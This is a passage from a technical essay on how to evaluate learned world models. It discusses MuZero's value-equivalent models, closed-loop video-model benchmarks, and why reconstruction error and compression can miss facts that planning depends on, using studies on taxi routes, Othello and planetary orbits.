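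Larger sets Π and V rule out more of these models. If V contains the function that is 0 everywhere, the model's expected rewards must match the environment's. If V also contains, for each state, a function that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and Π contains every policy, the transition probabilities must match too, which leaves only a correct model of the dynamics. Richens and colleagues' theorem about long goals is similar, since there too a wide enough range of uses determines the whole model.

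Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero searches through possible futures with a learned model. It trains the model on rewards, values and the actions that its search ranked highest, and never compares the model's output with the next board or screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) strengthened the connection with a version of the definition that drops the set V and requires the model to give the correct long-run value of every policy in Π. It showed that reducing a simplified form of MuZero's loss to zero would make the model equivalent in this sense.

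### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero still has to learn its model from limited data, nearly all of it from its own play. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how accurate the resulting model was. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

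Predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact over short horizons, but the error grew as the horizon lengthened to 5 or 10 steps. By this measure, the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data. He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of 4 or 8 actions from sampled states, and found that the models were less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave poor estimates of the policies that the same agents learned later. A planner with such a model may fail to recognise a better policy.

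MuZero normally limits this problem with a network that suggests promising actions, which keeps the search close to familiar behaviour. When He and colleagues gave every action equal weight, planning with the learned model worked to some degree for the pole but failed completely for the spacecraft and in Breakout. When they restored the suggestions, planning did better than the suggestions alone for the pole and the spacecraft, but not in Breakout.

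These experiments changed the policy but not the environment. They are still relevant to transfer, because a changed environment often requires behaviour that the agent never needed before. They do not show that a model trained on reconstruction would have done better, since He and colleagues did not test one. The researchers hypothesise that such a model might generalise better from little data, because each observation gives it more to learn from.

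### Details that may matter later

The model of the room with 34 wrong entries is ideal for fetching food from C2 but useless for almost anything else. If the food moves to B3, the agent can't plan a route there, even though it has been in the room the whole time. A model trained on value can lose information in the same way. Suppose every door in the training building is unlocked, so a door's colour has no effect on reward and the model doesn't encode it. If red doors are locked in the next building, the agent needs to distinguish doors by colour, but its representation doesn't include that information.

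A model trained on reconstruction would probably have kept the door's colour, because a door fills many pixels, but it might still have lost a small keyhole. Pixel error gives more weight to large things, and value gives more weight to things that affected past rewards, so neither reliably selects what a future task will need. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that training their encoder together with a model that predicts reward might make it focus on the road tiles, but that it might then need retraining for another task.

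A finite network cannot store everything, so it has to leave some details out. Training on a wide range of tasks enlarges the sets Π and V, which makes the model keep more, but this helps only with future tasks that resemble the training tasks. Whoever trains a general-purpose world model has to guess which details will matter, and reconstruction error on the training data cannot show whether they guessed well.

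### Scoring video models by what agents do with them

Modern video generators can produce output that looks almost real, which has made the question practical. Most tests of them are *open-loop* tests, in which the model generates a video and someone scores it. In a *closed-loop* test, an agent uses the model's predictions to choose an action, the environment responds, and the agent predicts again from the new observation. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) argues that closed-loop tests are closer to what matters in robotics, because small errors can add up and ruin control when the agent repeatedly acts on them.

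*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) runs such a test with the planning loop described earlier, using a video model to make the predictions. In one of the four tasks, an agent moves around a simulated building to identify an object that is partly hidden or at an awkward angle. A vision-language model (a language model that accepts images) succeeded in 50.3% of episodes on its own and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. With SVD, a generator about a tenth of that size, it succeeded in 61.0% after SVD had further training on examples of actions and the views that followed them.

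Zhang and colleagues compared success in this task with two properties of the videos. The first was visual quality, measured with programs trained to predict human preferences. High visual quality did not guarantee success. The second, which they call controllability, was associated with higher success. They calculated it by comparing the predicted views with the true ones using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, so controllability is itself a form of prediction accuracy. The result shows that a video can look good and still be wrong, but it does not show that accuracy is irrelevant. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites this result as a challenge to the assumption that a better Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos, means a better simulator. That is a reasonable warning, but *World-in-World* used a different measure of visual quality.

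Runway's commercial Gen4 model had the highest success rate in the recognition task, 64.8%, without any extra training on actions. In robot manipulation, the benefit depended on how capable the agent already was. The best video model raised a weaker policy's success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%, but raised the vision-language model's only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 episodes.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, measured how closely video scores track usefulness. They used 14 models to generate videos of a simulated two-armed robot and averaged 16 measures into a single score. The measures cover image quality, physical plausibility, depth and response to instructions. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the success of robot policies trained on the generated videos, and only 0.360 with success when the models planned the robot's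 actions.

The order of these figures is plausible, but the last two are imprecise because Shang and colleagues report task success for only six models. With so few, a 95% confidence interval around 0.360 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. The gap is clearer in the scores of individual models. Two commercial generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, scored 0.66 and 0.68 for image quality, against 0.35 for the robotics model Ctrl-World. For the accuracy of the robot arm's path, both scored 0.12 and Ctrl-World scored 0.48. Part of that difference arises because Ctrl-World receives the robot's actions, while the commercial models receive a written instruction. Human raters nevertheless gave the commercial models the highest marks for obeying physics.

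Researchers can also use a world model to evaluate robot policies without running a robot. Shang and colleagues found that both models they tested for this purpose overestimated success, and suggested that the models had partly overfitted to successful demonstrations. *ProWorld* (2026) supports that explanation. Its model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with real ones over 12 combinations of policy and task. Adding failures to the training data had raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.93, but it reduced the overestimation. According to the fitted lines, a policy that always failed in reality would have a predicted success rate of about 18% without failure data and about 11% with it. Ctrl-World's predictions had tracked the simulator closely in *WorldArena* but had a correlation of only 0.33 in *ProWorld*, so a model that evaluates policies well in one setting may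 do so poorly in another.

*WorldArena 2.0* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) repeated Ha and Schmidhuber's kind of experiment with current models, training robot policies inside seven world models and testing them in the simulator that those models imitate. On a bell-pressing task, the starting policy succeeded 44% of the time. Training in the best world model raised this to 75%, and training in the simulator itself raised it to 87%. Policies can therefore learn a good deal inside today's models, but success in simulation poorly predicted success on a physical robot. When six models were used to plan two tasks on a real robot, half of the twelve success rates were zero and the highest was 50%.

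*WorldArena 2.0* also provides a rare direct comparison between pixel error and success. It scored three models' predictions of touch-sensor images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as mean squared error falls. Wan 2.2 scored highest, at 21.3, and succeeded in every attempt to insert an HDMI plug. Vidar and Genie Envisioner had nearly the same score, at 14.0 and 13.4, but Vidar succeeded in 70% of attempts and Genie Envisioner in none. On a second task, lifting a bottle, all three failed every time, while a baseline policy with no world model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show that pixel error can be a poor predictor of success.

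Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company that opened its leaderboard in July 2026, tests decisions more cheaply. Each question gives the model a short history and five sequences of actions. Four are variations on one another and the fifth is random. The model predicts the total reward of each, and the benchmark selects the one with the highest prediction. Reka has already run all five in the real environment, so it can calculate

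normalized regret = (best − chosen) / (best − baseline)

where each term is a real reward and the baseline is the random sequence.

For example, suppose the five sequences really earn 100, 70, 60, 50 and 20, with the random one last. A model that predicts 80, 90, 40, 45 and 10 leads to choosing the second sequence, so its regret is (100 − 70)/(100 − 20) = 0.375. A regret of 1 would mean that the chosen sequence was no better than the random one. This is worse than picking one of the five at random, which gives an average regret of 0.5. Another model predicts 10, 7, 6, 5 and 2. Its regret is 0 because the order is correct, even though every prediction is far too low. Reka therefore reports the error in predicted reward as a second score.

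The test is open-loop, as Reka acknowledges, because the model never has to continue from the results of its choice. It also compares only five options, whereas a policy trained inside a model can search through a huge number and find errors that no fixed list of options would include.

These benchmarks are better evidence of usefulness than image quality, but most test a model on the kind of task and robot it trained for. The simulated buildings in *World-in-World* were new to the models that received extra training, so it tests their transfer to new layouts, but the actions and physics stayed the same.

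### Where reconstruction helps

One influential result seems to favour reconstruction. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling: Visual Details Matter in Atari*, trained agents entirely inside DIAMOND, a model that generates each frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Many earlier systems compressed frames into a small set of codes, which could lose small objects, such as the ball in Breakout, or change them from one frame to the next. Across 26 Atari games, DIAMOND's agents achieved an average score of 1.46, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, a record at the time for agents trained entirely inside a world model.

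Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report the other result in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, which describes DreamerV3, a later version of the Dreamer system. They trained one variant whose internal representation did not learn from reconstructing observations, and another whose representation did not learn from predicting task-related quantities such as reward. Performance fell much further in the variant without reconstruction.

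Reconstruction probably helps because it provides more feedback than reward does. A small colour image supplies 12,288 values to predict at every step, while the reward is a single number and is often zero. Until an agent wandering around the room finds food, it can learn from reward only that the reward is zero. If it learns to reconstruct what it sees, its representation has to record where it is and, when it is beside the door, whether the door is open. Both facts are useful once it finds food.

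So reconstruction can be a good training signal. That does not make it good evidence about a finished model, and neither experiment used it that way. Both teams judged their agents by reward. A fall in error from 0.05 to 0.002 might mean that a model has learned the layout of a room, while a further fall to 0.001 might mean that it has learned the wallpaper or that it has found the ball, since the average error is the same in either case.

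Reconstruction error is more informative when it is measured only on the parts of the frame that matter for the task. In the ball game, an experimenter can average over only the 12 values where the ball should be, so that a missing ball gives an error of 1 instead of 0.001. The experimenter can also start from one frame, try several different actions and compare each prediction with what actually follows, because a model that ignores the action will get most of them wrong. Both checks require the experimenter to know in advance which objects and actions the task depends on.

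## Why good compression does not show that a model is useful

Code length avoids one flaw of squared error. When a ball is equally likely to appear next in any of four places, a model minimizes squared error by drawing four faint balls, but it minimizes expected code length by giving each place a probability of 1/4. Code length also works for text, game moves and any other data made of symbols, and some researchers treat it as a general measure of what a model has learned. But it is still an average, and the fact that determines whether a plan works may contribute very little to it.

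### From probabilities to bits

Anyone who has a predictive model can use it to compress data. The standard method is arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) applied to large language models.

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Divide it among the possible next observations, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability, and keep the share of the observation that actually occurred.
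3. Divide that share in the same way for the following observation, and continue to the end of the data.
4. Store a binary fraction that falls inside the final interval.

Someone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every observation from the stored number. Each step multiplies the width of the interval by the probability of what happened. If the model gave three successive observations probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval has width 1/64, and it takes about six bits to specify a number inside it. For n observations, the code length is

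L = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = Σₜ −log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to observation t, based on everything before it. Rounding adds at most two bits. Each term of the sum is the model's *surprise* at one observation. An observation that the model was certain of costs nothing, while one to which it gave a probability of 1/1,000 costs about ten bits. Language models train by minimising this same sum, so for them a lower loss and better compression are the same thing.

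Part of the cost is unavoidable. If P stands for the true probabilities and Q for the model's, the average cost per observation is

H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The entropy H(P) is the number of bits that even a perfect model would need because of the randomness in the data. The divergence D(P‖Q) is the number of extra bits needed because of the model's errors, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are correct throughout the data. Nobody knows the exact entropy of real text or video, so a researcher who measures 2 bits per token cannot tell how much of that is randomness and how much is something the model has failed to learn.

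### One token in a thousand

Suppose three language models train on written logs of an agent in the room with the door. One token in every 1,000 reports whether the door is open when the agent reaches B2. The other 999 describe less important things. Model A tracks the button presses, so it always predicts the door's state correctly. Model B does not use the button presses and assigns a probability of 1/2 each to "open" and "closed", so its loss on that token is one bit. Model C does not use them either, but it is slightly better at predicting the style of the logs.

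| Model | Bits for the door token | Bits for the other 999 tokens | Average bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,998 | 1.998 |
| B | 1 | 1,998 | 1.999 |
| C | 1 | 1,988 | 1.989 |

Failing to track the door's position adds only 0.001 bits per token to model B's code length, and model C compresses the data best of the three. But a press closes an open door, so an agent has to know whether the door is open before it decides whether to press. With model B or C, it can only guess. If a plan depends on ten such doors and the agent cannot check them on the way, the plan always works with model A but works on average once in 1,024 attempts with model B or C.

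Guessing adds little to the code length in this example because the models' probabilities reflect their uncertainty. A model that gave the door's true position a probability of only 1/1,000 would need about ten bits to encode that token, which would be easier to notice. Confident mistakes add a lot to code length and missing knowledge adds little, but both can harm planning equally.

A language model can also compress a long document well without using anything from many pages earlier, because nearby words are enough to predict most of the text. Researchers usually report a language model's code length as *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the number of bits per token. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) tested three models designed for long texts and found that their perplexity was inconsistent with their performance on most tasks, which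 included answering questions and summarising. Llama 2, which could read only 4,096 tokens at a time, had a perplexity comparable to theirs. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), later work restored the correlation between perplexity and task performance by calculating perplexity only on the tokens that depend on the longer context.

The robotics company 1X made compression a target in its World Model Challenge. It released over 100 hours of robot video, converted into tokens, and argued that a lower loss means a better understanding of the training data. *1x world model sampling challenge* (Ho and Monas, 2024) offered $10,000 for the first entry to reach a loss of 8.0 on a private test set. In the version that *Generative World Modelling for Humanoids* (2025) describes, entrants predicted the next 17 frames as three grids of 32 by 32 tokens. Each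 grid has 1,024 tokens, so an object that fills a single cell, such as a small handle the robot has to grasp, counts about as much toward the loss as the door in the logs. 1X treated compression as an intermediate goal on the way to a later challenge about evaluation, according to a copy of the competition's documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether accurate next-step prediction produces a correct map. They built a street graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave the origin and destination, followed by directions such as "north" and "east". One data set contained only shortest routes, another contained routes that were shortest after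 random changes to the street lengths, and a third contained random walks. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token.

The models looked excellent by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model that learned from shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Researchers could also read the car's current intersection from the network's activations more than 90% of the time.

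Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by a model's routes by keeping the real intersections and adding streets missing from the real map only when a route required them. The map from the random-walk model contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the model's map.

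Vafa and colleagues use a game, cumulative Connect-4, to explain how a model can have high next-step accuracy without tracking the board. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 holds no information about the board. On a board with 1,000 rows, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. If the players choose at random among the legal columns, its code length also matches that of a perfect model, at about 2.8 bits per move, until the first column fills. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if it always gives non-zero probability to exactly the legal next steps, but coming close to this standard guarantees much less about what the model has recovered.

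They therefore proposed tests of longer continuations. One checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. They call this "sequence compression", but it is unrelated to code length. The other uses histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are legal in only one of those states. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

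| Training routes | Score for same state | Share of differences found | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The percentages in the headings are the chance of a detour at each turn. The shortest routes in training averaged about 40 tokens, so at a rate of 1%, roughly a third of routes would include at least one detour. Roughly a third also failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made the model fail.

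The model trained on random walks handled detours almost perfectly even though its implied map was full of impossible streets, so an incoherent map did not make it fragile in this test. A detour leaves every street where it was and only puts the car somewhere that an efficient route would not go. Random walks had already exposed the model to many such positions, and the result is further evidence that varied experience is valuable.

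Later work has also questioned how much of the failure comes from the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a 48-layer network did substantially better on the taxi data than a 12-layer network with about the same number of parameters. It also changed the test pairs so that none required planning over longer distances than in training, because a model that cannot plan a route may produce illegal turns even if its map is accurate. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses most of the 2024 scores, arguing that they reveal failures that next-step prediction misses.

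### A probe for inductive bias

The taxi study examined what a fixed model produces, while Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined how a trained model learns something new. A foundation model is a model that engineers train on a large body of data and then adapt to other tasks. If it has learned the states of an environment, it should use them when it extrapolates from a few examples. The *inductive bias probe* tests this with invented tasks.

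1. The experimenter chooses the set of states that the model should have learned, such as the positions on a game board.
2. The experimenter assigns each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, and labels 100 example sequences according to the states they lead to.
3. A copy of the model trains briefly on these examples.
4. The experimenter records the labels that this copy predicts for other sequences.
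5. The experimenter repeats the procedure with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Random labels leave no single correct answer for a state that was not among the examples. The probe therefore looks for a pattern across the invented tasks. Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the label predicted after training on data set D. The two measures are

R-IB = Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

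D-IB = 1 − Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different labels to sequences that lead to different states. In the room with the door, going up and then right leads to the same state as going right and then up, so a model with a high R-IB would nearly always give both routes the same label. A model that gives every sequence the same label has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

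### Orbits without a law of gravity

The main experiment used simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions, or 20 billion tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the model to give high probability to the correct bin, so training minimized code length.

The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain and 1 is perfect. The R² is this high partly because planets move little between observations. The published baseline errors imply that a program that repeats each planet's last position would have an R² of at least 0.998. But the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that program's, and its predictions remained accurate over long stretches of an orbit.

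In Newtonian mechanics, the planets' next positions depend on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers used a version of the probe for continuous states, with 100 invented tasks whose answers were simple functions of these quantities. The model often extrapolated similarly for very different states and differently for similar ones.

They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, using the true forces at 1% of the observations from our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of systems and ran a symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits the predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 +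 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance r. For comparison, a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples.

This comparison favours the simple method, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. Nobody could work out the absolute force from such an orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known force values from each test system in the training data. The model also failed in a variant where the two bodies had similar masses, and in the test on our solar system, where they had scaled the forces within each orbit so that the planet's mass no longer mattered. The failure therefore seems real, but the five formulas need cautious reading because they came from different random samples of one model's predictions, and a formula search on inaccurate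 predictions can return almost anything. The result shows that no simple law describes the predictions, but it doesn't show that the network contains five laws.

The team gave a similar task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but was not told that those values were forces. Most of their answers for the remaining positions were poor.

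### Othello boards that allow the same moves

The probe gave mixed results for simpler environments. In the *lattice* experiment, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of two to five positions. With five positions, every model's top prediction was always legal. Training on move sequences raised the R-IB of all five network types. For example, it rose from 0.268 to 0.483 for the transformer and from 0.456 to 0.782 for an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. The scores were high for the shortest lines but fell as the number of positions increased.

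In the board game Othello, two players place tiles on an 8 by 8 board. The trained models predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time. In the results below, "untrained" means a network of the same type that started the invented tasks with random parameters.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on games | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
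| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on 20 million games left the transformer's R-IB unchanged, within the margin of error. The other networks became better at treating identical boards alike, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart.

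A likely reason, according to Vafa and colleagues, is that a model that only has to predict the next move can treat two different boards as one if they allow the same next moves. Consistent with this, every network confused boards with the same legal moves more often than boards with different ones. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for other pairs. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

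A model can group together boards that have the same legal next moves without losing anything that matters for the next prediction. The boards may allow different moves later in the game, but the model receives the full list of moves played so far at every step, so it can work out the new legal moves then. Representing the whole board in advance would therefore help it little.

The trained models had nevertheless learned something useful. Vafa and colleagues set three new tasks that depended on the board, such as deciding which colour had more tiles. Training on games improved every network's accuracy on all three. On the colour task, the transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6%.

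They also report that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and found correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, which they printed without signs. Recalculating the correlations with prediction loss from the published scores of the ten trained and untrained networks gives the same sizes, but the opposite direction from the one claimed. A higher ratio went with a higher loss, and so worse performance. The untrained networks contribute to this, because they separated boards well but did poorly on the new tasks. The probe describes how a model extrapolates, but these correlations do not show that a model with a good score will do well on new tasks.

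The probe also differs from moving an agent to a changed environment. It gives the model a new task but keeps the dynamics the same, so the planets still obey the same law of gravity and Othello still has the same rules. When an agent's button moves to another cell, the task stays the same but the dynamics change.

### Kepler and Newton in the same architecture

Despite the orbit result, training on prediction can produce a Newtonian model. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows this by changing three things about how a transformer learned to predict orbits.

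Liu and colleagues first replaced the 7,000 bins with continuous coordinates. A transformer starts with no information about which bins are neighbours and has to learn this from the data. In the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear estimate of a planet's coordinates from the network's representation of the bins had an R² of only 0.86. In these estimates, a planet on a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud, so the network had no precise measure of distance for calculating a force.

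Another problem with continuous coordinates was that small prediction errors built up over many steps until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why bins had worked better than continuous coordinates in the earlier study. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

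The model still did not become Newtonian until they shortened its context, the number of past positions it could see. In Newtonian mechanics, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one. For a short time step Δt,

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before − GM · r_now · Δt² / |r_now|³

where r is the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the star.

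Liu and colleagues could read the force from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.999 when the network had a context of two positions, but this fell to about 0.9 with a context of 100. The long-context model instead represented the dimensions and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit, with an R² of about 0.998. It seemed to predict as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

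The same type of network with the same kind of objective can learn to represent forces, so the failure is not inherent to prediction. But prediction error was not enough to tell which model the network had learned. The long-context, Keplerian model had the lower error, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. Anyone looking for forces would therefore have picked the wrong model by choosing the one with the lower error.

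The difference would matter if a passing object knocked a planet onto a new path. A model that fits one ellipse to 100 past positions would mix the old orbit with the new one until the old positions dropped out of its context. A model that uses only the last two positions would predict correctly again almost at once. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian models would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

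Their experiment was also easier because every orbit had the same value of GM, so the network could learn the strength of the star's gravity once and reuse it. In the earlier study, the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten. Two positions do not reveal a star's mass, because it shows only in how the path bends, and seeing the bend takes at least three. A short context makes a model focus on local rules, but it also removes the evidence about which environment the model is in. The researchers found the forces by looking for them in the network's activations, which shows that the information is present but not that the network would use it for a new task.

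### The case for compression

The idea that good compression reflects understanding has a long history. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 to the *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, and the Hutter Prize of 2006, which rewards the compression of Wikipedia. The principle recommends the model M that minimises the total

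L(M) + L(data | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(data | M) is the code length of the data when M makes the predictions. A model that memorises the data has a small second term but a huge first one. The total is small only if a short description accounts for a lot of data, and this usually requires finding a real regularity.

The principle can be defended against the example of one token in 1,000. Suppose the rule that the button opens and closes the door takes 100 bits to write down. It saves 0.001 bits per token, so it saves 100 bits over 100,000 tokens and 20 million bits over 20 billion. The best possible compressor of a long log would certainly include it.

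The Solomonoff predictor is an idealised predictor that no computer can run exactly. It averages the predictions of every possible program, giving shorter programs more weight. Delétang and colleagues show that its code length exceeds that of any program q by at most the length of q in bits, however long the data are. If the correct program is 100 bits long, the predictor needs at most 100 bits more than that program to encode all the data, so it cannot keep guessing at doors indefinitely.

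The argument therefore supports treating compression as a sign of understanding only when it is the best possible compression. A real network stops learning before it reaches that point, and its code length does not show what it has failed to learn. Even an ideal compressor cannot choose between two equally long rules that fit all the data equally well, such as "the door opens when the button is pressed" and "the door opens at set times".

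The strongest evidence from real models linking compression to usefulness is a correlation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how well 31 public language models compressed recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They counted bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently. They then compared the results with average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, so models that needed fewer bits had higher scores. A straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Compression is also a practical test because researchers can keep replacing the text with newer material that no model has seen in training. Huang and colleagues excluded Qwen models from their mathematics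 results because those models had probably seen benchmark questions.

The correlation has several limits, most of which the researchers state themselves:

- The text has to match the skill. Compression of web pages was a much weaker predictor of mathematics scores than compression of mathematics papers.
- The study covered only base models, which have not had further training to follow instructions. Models with that training no longer predict ordinary text well.
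- No model could use more than 1,900 tokens of context, so the result does not cover long documents, where the relationship is weaker.
- All the models were already competent, and the relationship may not hold for models that have not yet acquired the skills in question.

Later work has also challenged the claim that performance improves linearly with compression. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested code models on more programming languages and tasks and found a logarithmic relationship, so the same reduction in bits brings different gains at different levels of compression. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) points out that language models can be turned into good compressors, but ordinary compressors predict poorly when used as language models. It proves an equivalence between good language models and good compressors only for a class it calls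 monotone.

These results are consistent with the door example. An average over 12 benchmarks reflects thousands of separate facts and skills, and a model that compresses better has usually learned more of them. Code length is therefore a good way to rank general-purpose models by the breadth of their knowledge, but it is a much weaker guide to whether a given model has learned the one fact a plan depends on. The benchmarks also consist of questions with fixed answers, and none requires an agent to act in an environment. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends the approach to complete agents by counting the bits that an agent with tools and a search procedure still needs to reproduce an acceptable result.

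Code length is more informative about transfer when the data come from a new source. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, was trained mainly on text, but Delétang and colleagues found that it compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The specialised formats were less effective, with PNG compressing the images to 58.5% and FLAC the speech to 30.3%. These figures exclude the size of the model, which matters under the minimum description length principle. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but the total was 1,409% when the parameters were included.

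A model can compress familiar data well and still do badly on other kinds of data. When data was split into blocks of 2,048 bytes, a small transformer trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size, while the ordinary compression program gzip compressed it to 48.1%. On pieces of photographs, gzip reached 68.6%, but the transformer's output was more than twice the size of the original.

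## How to measure the difference between two environments

An agent can do well on training reward, reconstruction error and code length without having learned the one fact its plan depends on, which is why it helps to test it in a changed environment. But the meaning of the result depends on what changed and by how much. Coping with new rules is stronger evidence of a learned world model than coping with new wallpaper.

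### Six changes to one room

Take the room with the door again, with the button in A3, the food in C2 and the door closed at the start. Besides the actions A, transition function T, observation function Ω and reward function R, its formal description now needs an initial-state distribution p(s₀), which gives the probability of each starting state. An experimenter could change the room in any of these ways:

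| Change | Example | Part of the description that moves | Shortcut it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The brown door is now green | Ω | Recognising the door by its colour |
| Layout | The door moves from row 2 to row 3 | T, and Ω because the door is visible from different cells | Walking a memorised route |
| Starting state | The door starts open | p(s₀) | Always pressing the button once, which now closes the door |
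| Goal | The food moves to B1 | R | Heading for C2 out of habit |
| Actions | "Dash", which slides the agent right until something stops it, replaces "right" | A and T | Repeating a fixed list of actions |
| One rule | The button works in A1 instead of A3 | T | Pressing in the top left corner |

The classification depends partly on how the programmer wrote the environment. If the program stores the map as part of the state, a new layout is a new starting state and T stays the same. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, class the generated mazes of MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds, as changes of state. Of the 55 environments they reviewed, 42 varied the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone. They explain that it is easier to rearrange or repaint objects than to build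 a simulator with adjustable rules. So the benchmarks of that time were weakest on changes in dynamics, which matter most for a world model.

A test can also change how other agents behave while the physics stays the same. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose model learns to accelerate when the next car moves rather than when the light turns green. The two events coincide as long as the other drivers obey the lights. A reckless driver changes T if the other drivers count as part of the environment. If they count as separate agents, T stays the same and only the situations the car meets are new.

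### Families of environments

Most benchmarks use a whole family of environments and not just one pair. The standard description of a family is the *contextual Markov decision process*, which Kirk and colleagues write, in slightly different symbols, as

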